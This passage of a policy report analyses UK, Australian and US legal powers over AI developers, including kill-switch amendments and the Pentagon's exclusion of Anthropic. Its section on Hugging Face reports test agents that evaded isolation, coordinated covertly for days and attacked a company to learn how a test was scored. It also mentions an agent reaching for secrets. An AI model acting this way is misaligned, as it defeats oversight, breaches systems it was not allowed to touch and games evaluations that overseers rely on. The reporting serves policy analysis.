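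The Bill gives ministers a separate power to direct regulators, which they could use when a threat affects a whole sector and there is no time to write to every company. The UK government's *Power to direct regulators* gives the example of a hostile state invading one of Britain's partners. If the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that attacks on Britain had become more likely, the minister could direct regulators to update their guidance so that companies strengthened their defences.

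Five regulators could receive such a direction:

- the Civil Aviation Authority
- Ofcom, which regulates communications
- Ofgem, which regulates energy
- the Drinking Water Quality Regulator for Scotland
- the Information Commission, which regulates data protection and some digital services.

The power does not cover regulators that are part of other government departments or the devolved governments. A direction must again be necessary for national security and proportionate to the risk, and the minister must normally lay it before Parliament.

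The Bill also provides for a milder instrument, a statement of strategic priorities, in which the minister could set objectives for all the regulators. They would then have a legal duty to try to achieve those objectives. This resembles Herbert Morrison's division of labour for the nationalised industries. Both instruments concern the security of essential services, so a minister could use them to promote better protection against hacking but not to manage an AI developer's release schedule.

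### How an AI developer could come under the Bill

#### As the operator of a data centre

According to the memorandum, the Bill covers a data centre of 1 megawatt or more if it serves customers. If it serves only its owner's business, the threshold is 10 megawatts. Ofcom and the government would regulate these sites jointly.

If a developer built a 100-megawatt data centre in Wales and used it only to train its own models, the site would exceed the higher threshold of 10 megawatts. The developer would become a regulated company, and the minister could direct it. A rival with a 6-megawatt site for its own research would not be covered unless it began renting out space to others.

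If a developer rents computers in someone else's data centre, the data centre's operator is the regulated company. The operator could cut off power to a training run but could not tell the developer how to test its models.

#### As the provider of a cloud service

The 2018 Regulations already cover cloud computing, defined as a digital service that gives access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the definition's scope has caused some uncertainty and that the Bill is meant to clarify it.

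A developer might rent British banks space on its servers, where they store documents and run their own versions of its models, with each bank able to use more of the servers as demand rises. This looks like a cloud service, which the Information Commission would regulate. A simple chatbot is harder to classify because it also runs on shared computers, but its customers are buying answers rather than the use of those computers.

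The Bill may also treat a group's cloud business and its AI laboratory separately. Google, for example, sells cloud computing and owns Google DeepMind. If one company in the group provides the cloud service and another trains the models, a direction to the first would not necessarily bind the second.

#### As a critical supplier

A regulator can bring a company under the Bill's duties by designating it as a critical supplier. To be designated, the company must supply an essential or digital service and depend on computer systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be capable of disrupting essential services, with a significant impact on the economy or daily life.

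A 2024 ransomware attack shows why the government wants this category. The attackers hit a supplier to the National Health Service (NHS), causing hospitals to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures.

Suppose an electricity network relies on an American developer's model, run on the developer's own servers, to predict demand and prevent blackouts. Ofgem could designate the developer if a cyber attack on those servers could leave a city without power. The developer would not meet the test for designation if the network used the model only to draft emails, and it probably would not meet the test if engineers could switch to another model within minutes.

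Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that this route could also cover the developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. That seems doubtful in most cases. A network that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers could keep using it if the developer's systems failed or the developer went out of business. The developer may not be supplying the network with anything. The argument is stronger if the network depends on regular updates from the developer, since an attacker could tamper with them.

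A regulator decides whether to designate a developer. A minister might direct Ofgem to investigate the network's suppliers, but Ofgem would presumably still have to find that the developer met the test for designation.

#### By a later change to the rules

Parliament could also bring developers under the Bill more directly. Clause 24 of the Bill as introduced lets the minister add new "essential activities" by regulations, which both Houses must approve. An activity must be essential to the economy or to the daily functioning of society. Providing an AI model that most hospitals and banks depended on might qualify, but training an experimental model that nobody yet used almost certainly would not. The second case matters more for an order about training.

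Clause 30 lets such rules cover companies that serve Britain from abroad. This gives the minister legal authority over an American developer, but an order would still be difficult to enforce in California.

### Shutting out a vendor

In the summer of 2026 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took over the Bill because the department that wrote it no longer existed. The government proposed 64 amendments. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) indicates that some would change who can exercise the powers of direction, which the original text gives to the Secretary of State.

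Other amendments concerned suppliers that the government distrusts. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* quotes Lord Holmes, a peer who follows technology policy, as saying they would create "a parallel high-risk vendor regime". Ministers could also set up a scheme requiring companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them.

The bill extends the approach of the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which the government used against Huawei, to other industries. If ministers considered a Chinese AI developer a threat, for example, they could try to keep its models out of the electricity network. As with telecoms, this would put only commercial pressure on the developer.

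### The "kill switch" amendments

Some MPs wanted a much stronger power. Alex Sobel's amendment would have created a power to shut down data centres and AI systems if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to life, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported it, including John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservatives George Freeman and Desmond Swayne.

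The amendment would have required data centre operators to prepare for an emergency by installing equipment for shutting systems down and practising using it. It would also have provided for reports on possible causes of an emergency, such as AI systems that could escape human oversight. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) describes the powers as "last-resort".

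Under the amendment, the government would have had to give operators as much notice as possible of a shutdown, and operators could have challenged it in the High Court. Before switching back on, an operator would have had to take steps to reduce the risk and start monitoring for incidents.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued that Britain could not call itself sovereign over AI unless it could "pull the plug" on a threat on its own soil. His argument is strongest for a system already causing harm from a British data centre, because without the power to shut it down, the minister would have to rely on the operator's goodwill.

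A data centre may serve many customers, so turning off a whole building to stop one AI system could also cut off a hospital's records. The power to shut down a single system would therefore be the more useful part of the amendment. The shutdown equipment also creates a risk, because a hacker who gained control of it could cause the disruption the Bill is meant to prevent.

The government did not endorse the amendment, and the Commons passed the Bill without it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, took up the idea in the Lords in September. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the objection that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. British businesses might depend on a model that runs in Virginia, where a British shutdown could not reach it.

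Lord Clement-Jones also proposed giving the AI Security Institute powers over standards, inspection and enforcement, according to a UK Parliament list of amendments. The institute now relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. A power to inspect would let it examine a model before an emergency, when there is still time for measures milder than a shutdown.

Ministers seem to have accepted part of the argument. Howse (2026) reported on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Restricting access differs from stopping training because it applies to an existing model and leaves the developer free to build the next one.

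### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often by using other software. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 of these agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged around 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

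METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. After the attack, Anthropic checked its own agents and found similar incidents.

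Clause 43 would probably not have let a British minister direct anyone in response to the attack. The bill is about essential services, and Hugging Face does not provide one in Britain. The agents belonged to OpenAI, an American developer that was running a test. Even a minister who could direct OpenAI would first have needed to know that something was wrong, and OpenAI itself did not notice for days.

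On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the government had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems "act beyond their instructions". In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He also said the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services against new threats.

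### The October clause on AI incidents

A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed a new clause to help officials understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government would consult industry and make further regulations before settling the details.

Press accounts differ widely on the scope of the clause. Smith wrote that it would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models. Companies that refused could face sanctions. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a narrower government power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent caused an incident.

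The accounts are compatible if officials can inspect and test only after an incident of this kind. On that reading, the clause would give the government powers like those of an air accident investigator, who can examine the wreckage and question the manufacturer but does not decide which aircraft it may build. Neither account describes a power to halt training or block a release.

Smith objected that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and so should not discourage their developers. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. These delays predate the clause, so they do not show how many more it would cause. A duty to cooperate after a serious incident should also put off fewer developers than a requirement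 to get approval before every release.

Her complaint about the timing is more persuasive. The government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left the Lords little time to examine a new kind of power over foreign companies. It also planned to settle much of the detail later in regulations, which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend.

Miller, whose company HelmGuard sells AI security, thought the clause was too weak. He argued that most businesses have little idea what their agents are doing, so they have no oversight to lose. HelmGuard once found one of its own agents trying to fetch secret information from its live systems. The company's defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident, and reporting such a near miss would be voluntary under the Bill.

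When MPs debated the Bill on 24 November, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover. By Miller's account, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. The answer is surprising because the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated for days without their developer's knowledge, seems an obvious example. A harder case would be a company telling an agent to search the company's network for weaknesses and the agent briefly straying into a supplier's network. Lawyers could argue at length about whether anyone had lost control.

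### Australia's emergency powers

Australia already has much of what Sobel proposed. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers assets in 11 sectors, from energy and health care to data storage and processing. The Act can cover a data centre or cloud company that handles important data for the government or for other critical infrastructure. A developer that used its computers only to train its own models might well fall outside the Act.

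Section 32 lets the minister order a company to do, or not to do, a specified thing if there is a risk of conduct prejudicial to security, such as sabotage or espionage. The minister can use this power only if the domestic intelligence agency has given the company an adverse security assessment, officials have tried in good faith to negotiate, and no other regulatory system could address the risk. Clause 43 of the British Bill similarly requires a direction to be necessary, but it does not require an outside assessment.

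In 2021 Australia added stronger powers for serious cyber incidents. They apply when an incident is affecting critical infrastructure, or is about to, and threatens the country's stability, defence or security. The minister can then authorise three steps:

1. **Demand information.** The company has to tell the government what is happening.
2. **Order action.** The company has to take specified steps, and disobedience can lead to up to two years in prison.
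3. **Intervene directly.** The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, can access the company's computers, change them or disconnect them.

The minister can order action or intervene only if the company is unwilling or unable to resolve the incident. Intervention also requires the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister. Each authorisation lasts at most 20 days.

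Direct intervention can help when a company does not know how to remove an intruder or has lost control of its own AI agents, problems that the threat of a fine will not fix. But government engineers may not understand the company's systems and could make things worse. British officials faced a simpler version of this problem at Scunthorpe, where the existing workforce continued to run the furnaces.

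### The two test orders

The table compares what each power would allow if the developer, or the data centre it uses, came under the law in question.

| Power | General test order: put safety testing ahead of release dates | Specific test order: stop training one model for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| British direction to a regulated company | Not allowed | Allowed only if training threatens essential computer systems and national security |
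| British direction to a regulator | Not allowed, though tougher guidance on cyber security is possible | Not allowed |
| October clause on AI incidents | Probably not allowed, though officials might require tests | Probably not allowed |
| Sobel's amendment, which the Commons did not adopt | Not allowed | Possible in an emergency, at a British data centre |
| Australian direction under section 32 | Not allowed | Arguable if there is a threat such as sabotage |
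| Australian emergency powers | Not allowed | Possible in a serious cyber incident, for 20 days at a time |

These powers would not authorise a general order to "put safety first", because they deal with particular threats or incidents. Such an order does not specify an action with a deadline, and it would apply even when no computer system was in danger.

Whether the minister could order a 90-day halt to training depends on the reason for it. If an agent in training at a British data centre escaped its test environment and started interfering with computers that hold NHS records, the minister could reasonably find that there was a security compromise, a risk to national security and a need to stop the training run. But a 90-day halt would be hard to justify as proportionate if the engineers could repair the damage in a week. In Australia, a halt of that length would need five successive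 authorisations, and the emergency might be over before the second.

Suppose that nothing has gone wrong, but tests show that a half-trained model is already better at hacking than any person. The minister could argue that the model threatens essential systems. The developer would reply that a model on the developer's own servers threatens nobody until someone releases it or it escapes. A court might accept the minister's argument if there was evidence that the model was likely to escape. If tests showed instead that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, clause 43 would probably not apply, because the danger would not come from a compromised computer system.

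In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion about British law. It listed a lack of powers to restrict or halt unsafe AI development among ten weaknesses, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under the bill, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a model's release. The regulator could carry out the specific test order without waiting for a cyber attack. It could also achieve much of the general order by blocking a model's release until independent experts had checked the developer's safety claims.

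## The Pentagon and Anthropic: compulsion and blacklisting under US law

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told the developer Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government threatened to compel it under a Korean War-era law, then shut it out of military supply chains instead. Two courts have since reviewed that exclusion, each under a different statute, and reached opposite results.

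The British MPs who proposed a shutdown power wanted protection against dangerous AI systems, but the Pentagon wanted a developer to remove restrictions. Many of the legal issues are the same, because a loosely worded power to order more testing could also let an official order less.

### What each side wanted

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only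 in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

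Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which a commander under attack could hardly wait for.

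Michael later gave a broader reason on CNBC. He said that the Pentagon's supply chain consists of weapons developers, so a model they cannot use for weapons is a risk to that supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks.

The disagreement was mainly about who should decide which uses were acceptable. Anthropic said its two limits had not affected any government mission, and the Pentagon said it had no plans to cross them. But the Pentagon did not want a private company to be able to refuse a lawful use, and Anthropic did not want to rely on the government's view of what was lawful.

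### The ultimatum and the ban

The dispute came to a head within ten days:

- **24 February.** Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.
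- **26 February.** Amodei refused in public. He accepted that the Pentagon, and not private companies, makes military decisions. He had already offered to help it move to another supplier.
- **27 February.** President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
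- **3–4 March.** Hegseth signed the formal designation, and Anthropic received his letter the next day.

Federal agencies began to comply on the day of the president's post. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, and the Treasury soon cut off access to Claude.

Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". OpenAI had announced its own classified contract on 28 February, claiming limits similar to Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, note a debate over whether those limits went beyond existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change.

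Most of the government's orders went to agencies and contractors. Anthropic itself had to keep serving the military during the phase-out, and Trump threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful. Otherwise, the designation was the kind that shuts a company out of a market, like Britain's designation of Huawei.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the powers relevant to an AI developer. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though in this analysis he gives the government a fair chance on some points.

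- **Priority orders.** The president can require a company to fill a defence order before any other. The government uses this power regularly, including for software.
- **Compelled contracts.** The president can require a company to accept and perform a contract if he finds it capable of doing so.
- **Allocation.** The president can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War and has used it little since.
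- **Information demands.** A separate part of the Act, Title VII, lets the government collect information from companies.

President Biden used Title VII of the Defense Production Act in a 2023 executive order that required AI companies to report on their training, their model weights and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. The order, which President Trump later revoked, gave the government no power to change a model or halt its training. But Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a developer to argue that it does not cover AI at all.

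Wilfully disobeying a priority or allocation order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a large developer, but its managers would take the risk of prison seriously. The Act is also temporary, though Congress has extended it many times. When Hegseth made his threat, it ran through September 2026, so any order after that would need another extension.

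### Three things the government might demand

Hegseth's threat did not make clear exactly what an order would require. The Act supports some possible demands much better than others.

#### Supplying Claude first

If the Pentagon needed Claude to analyse satellite images when Anthropic's servers were full, a priority order could put the Pentagon's requests ahead of a bank's. The Act is ordinarily used this way, and Anthropic was not resisting that use.

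#### Supplying Claude on other terms

An order to supply Claude without the two contractual limits is a closer case. The answer depends on whether those limits are part of the product.

The government could say that Claude has the same weights whatever the contract allows, while Anthropic could say that it sells no unrestricted version. A similar dispute could arise with a van-hire firm that forbids customers to carry explosives. The government could say that it wants the same van with one clause removed, and the firm could reply that it has never offered a van for that use.

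Under the Act's regulations, a company may reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The government could also rely on the president's power to allocate services on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side was certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. That seems right on the wording alone, but courts have had few occasions to interpret the power.

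#### Retraining Claude

Removing limits from a contract does not change what Claude has learned to refuse. If the Pentagon wanted a model that never refused a military request, Anthropic might have to train one.

A retrained model looks much more like a new product. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the court that hears military appeals, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it had wanted to make companies supply products they do not normally make. Some federal agencies take the broader view that Congress already has. The government could also point to the Act's definition of services, which includes the development of critical technology.

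The FBI made a similar demand in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a New York magistrate judge refused to order Apple to help because Congress had not given the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in courts' powers, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the president compel companies. The Pentagon would therefore have a stronger legal position than the FBI did, but retraining would still be the hardest of the three demands to defend.

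#### The threat by itself

Hegseth never issued an order under the Act. Baker observes that a power can get a company to agree even if no one invokes it, much as the Treasury's unused power over the Bank of England gave the Chancellor the final say on interest rates. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the deadline. But Anthropic refused despite the threat, and the government turned to a different law.

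### Two supply-chain statutes

The Pentagon made two designations, one under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress wrote the first law after concluding in 2010 that global supply chains had left military computer systems open to attack. The typical danger would be a foreign spy agency hiding a back door in a router before the Pentagon buys it.

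| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | Much the same |
| What exclusion covers | Contracts and subcontracts for the military's national security systems | The department's contracts, or potentially all federal contracts if other officials issue orders too |
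| Notice to the company | None required | Normally 30 days, with a chance to respond |
| Court review | In a district court, but the section restricts review if the government limits disclosure of its reasons | Directly in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |

National security systems include those the military uses for intelligence, for commanding its forces or as part of a weapon. Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to consult procurement officials, put his findings in writing and notify Congress.

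Before March 2026, only one use of either law had been publicly reported. In September 2025, the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, from intelligence contracts. Anthropic was the first American company known to receive such a designation.

Neither statute supported everything Trump and Hegseth had announced. Section 3252 does not apply to civilian agencies. A government-wide exclusion under the 2018 Act would have needed orders from the homeland security secretary and the intelligence director as well as Hegseth. Endrias and Rozenshtein therefore found no apparent statutory basis for the president's ban.

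Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" went further still. Amazon and Google are Pentagon contractors that also sell computing power to Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped those sales, even for work unrelated to the military. Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a company from certain contracts and tell a contractor not to use it as a subcontractor on a national security system, but it does not let him decide whom contractors deal with in their other business.

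### The California judgment

Anthropic split its challenge into two cases, both filed on 9 March, because challenges under the 2018 Act must go to the D.C. Circuit. The California case concerned section 3252, the president's ban and Hegseth's announcement. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin made a preliminary ruling for Anthropic on 26 March. She gave her full judgment on 27 August.

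Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March, after the public announcements. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version first.

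The government dropped the claim that Anthropic had a back door. It also accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to understand. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the memorandum called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

That phrase did the government a good deal of harm, because it linked the security finding to Anthropic's public criticism. Lin ruled against the government on four main grounds:

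- **Free speech.** The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Courts sometimes weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's needs as a customer. Lin thought that this test did not apply, but that Anthropic would have won under it too.
- **Fair process.** The Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to a fair process before the government acted, and the government had shown no urgency that justified skipping it.
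- **The statute.** Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon also conceded that it had made procedural errors, and its records did not show which milder measures it had considered.
- **Reasoning.** The decision was arbitrary. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and the Pentagon was still seeking a contract with it afterwards.

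Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the broad penalties imposed on top of that choice. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim based on the separation of powers.

The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Thayer argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, 2026). Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and had filed a brief for the government in the other case. His argument is a clearer reason to change suppliers than to ban private dealings with Anthropic.

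### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington case went the other way from the start, when three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while they reviewed it. They weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during the US war with Iran. But they agreed to hear the case quickly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

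On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. It disagreed with Lin in large part because the two statutes are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling something. Anthropic controls how it trains Claude, and training can make Claude refuse a task. On this reading, the company did not have to intend harm, and it made no difference that Anthropic could not reach Claude after installation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act required the same malicious intent as section 3252, according to the law firm Steptoe's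 *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same events. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Lin noted a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and said Anthropic had worked promptly with the agency to resolve it.

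The majority also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. In the California case, the government's evidence was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had talked to a contractor and questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The government did not dispute that, before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

On the First Amendment, the majority held that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. It accepted that the Pentagon had failed to follow the 2018 Act's procedure for hearing from the company first, but called the error harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning is awkward because an official who has firmly made up his mind could always say the same, so the companies most in need of a hearing might lose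 the right to one. The British Supreme Court was much stricter in the Bank Mellat case, where it held that the Treasury should have heard from the bank before cutting it off from Britain's financial sector.

The majority's reading of "any person" is easier to defend, because Congress used a broader term there than in section 3252. But the limits of that reading are unclear. AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, and software licences often restrict how customers can use a product. If either can count as manipulation, the main limit on the power is whether a court thinks the Secretary's concern was reasonable. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could use the Act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants.

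### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

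Two days later the petition was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. But an earlier forecast in this dispute has been only partly right. Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in March that the designation would not survive in court. They were right about section 3252, the law they thought Hegseth had used, but the designation under the 2018 Act has survived so far.

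For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the 2018 Act, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation under section 3252 and related action by other agencies. Contractors do not have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. For example, the Pentagon could tell a company that makes missiles and also runs an office canteen not to use Claude on the missile contract, but the 2018 Act would give the Pentagon no obvious reason to object to the canteen using it.

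Anthropic has continued to do business despite the exclusion, including with parts of the government. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a reported valuation of almost $2 trillion. The company might have fared much worse if Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had taken full effect.

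### Can the president act without a statute?

In the classic case, Youngstown, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which he had ordered to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Congress had given the government some powers to take property, including one in the Defense Production Act, but Truman had not used them. His lawyers said the Act's procedure was too slow.

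Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that later courts have treated as the main guide. He described three situations:

1. **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and everything Congress can give him.
2. **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** The president has to rely on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the result may depend on events.
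3. **Congress has opposed it.** The president's power is at its lowest, and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

The Defense Production Act would authorize a priority order for Claude, but it would authorize an order to retrain Claude only if a court read the Act broadly. Hegseth's ban on private dealings with Anthropic had a weaker legal basis, because Congress had listed the actions the Secretary could take against a supplier and such a ban was not among them.

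The government's stronger reply is that Youngstown concerned the seizure of private property, whereas an agency that stops using Claude is only choosing a supplier. That argument covers only the government's own purchases. The government can also argue that the president commands the armed forces, and the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to interfere during a war. But Truman was also fighting a war when the Supreme Court struck down his order. Lin's rejection of the separation-of-powers claim suggests that a company may do better with a statute or a constitutional right than with a general complaint about presidential power.

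### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to use clear language before reading a law to give the government a power of vast economic or political importance. In early 2026 the Supreme Court held that a law letting the president "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency or national security laws, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

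A developer ordered to retrain its model could argue that the Defense Production Act does not authorize the order. Congress passed the Act decades before anyone trained a large AI model, and presidents have not used it to force a company to redesign its product. A court might expect Congress to have mentioned such a power if it had meant to grant it.

The government answers that the Act is openly about directing the economy. Congress gave the president broad powers to compel companies, so a court need not infer them from a vague phrase about something else. An order to one company may also be too small to count as a major question, although that would be harder to argue if the order changed how every frontier developer trained its models.

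The D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that this doctrine does not always prevail when national security is involved. According to Steptoe, the majority held that courts should resolve any ambiguity in the 2018 Act in the government's favour because national security was at stake, which is nearly the opposite of requiring a clear statement from Congress.

### Is a model's design protected speech?

Lin's First Amendment ruling concerned retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She did not need to decide whether Claude's design is speech, which would be the main issue if the government ordered Anthropic to retrain the model.

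A developer could argue that it makes editorial choices when it trains a model, such as whether the model will help plan an assassination or how it will discuss a war. An order to reverse those choices would then make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court recognised that a company's use of algorithms to choose what to show people is sometimes protected expression.

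The opposing argument is that a model is also a tool. A government that buys a drone can require its guidance software to follow the pilot's commands without making the manufacturer express an opinion about war. Several justices in NetChoice questioned how far the case's principle extends to algorithms, and a trained model's answers are even further than those algorithms' output from anything the developer decided to say.

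The strength of a compelled-speech argument probably depends on what the government orders. A court would readily find compelled speech if the government told a developer to make its chatbot praise the president. The claim would be weak if the order were to make a targeting system recognise tanks more accurately. An order to remove Claude's refusals about surveillance would fall somewhere between these, because it would change both what the tool can do and the values Anthropic had trained into it.

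### The two test orders

The Defense Production Act, like the British steel Act, is meant to get companies to produce and supply things. It is therefore much less suited to ordering a company to slow down than to ordering it to deliver.

| Power | General test order: put safety testing ahead of release dates | Specific test order: stop training one model for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order or compelled contract | Not allowed, though the government might be able to order particular tests | Not allowed |
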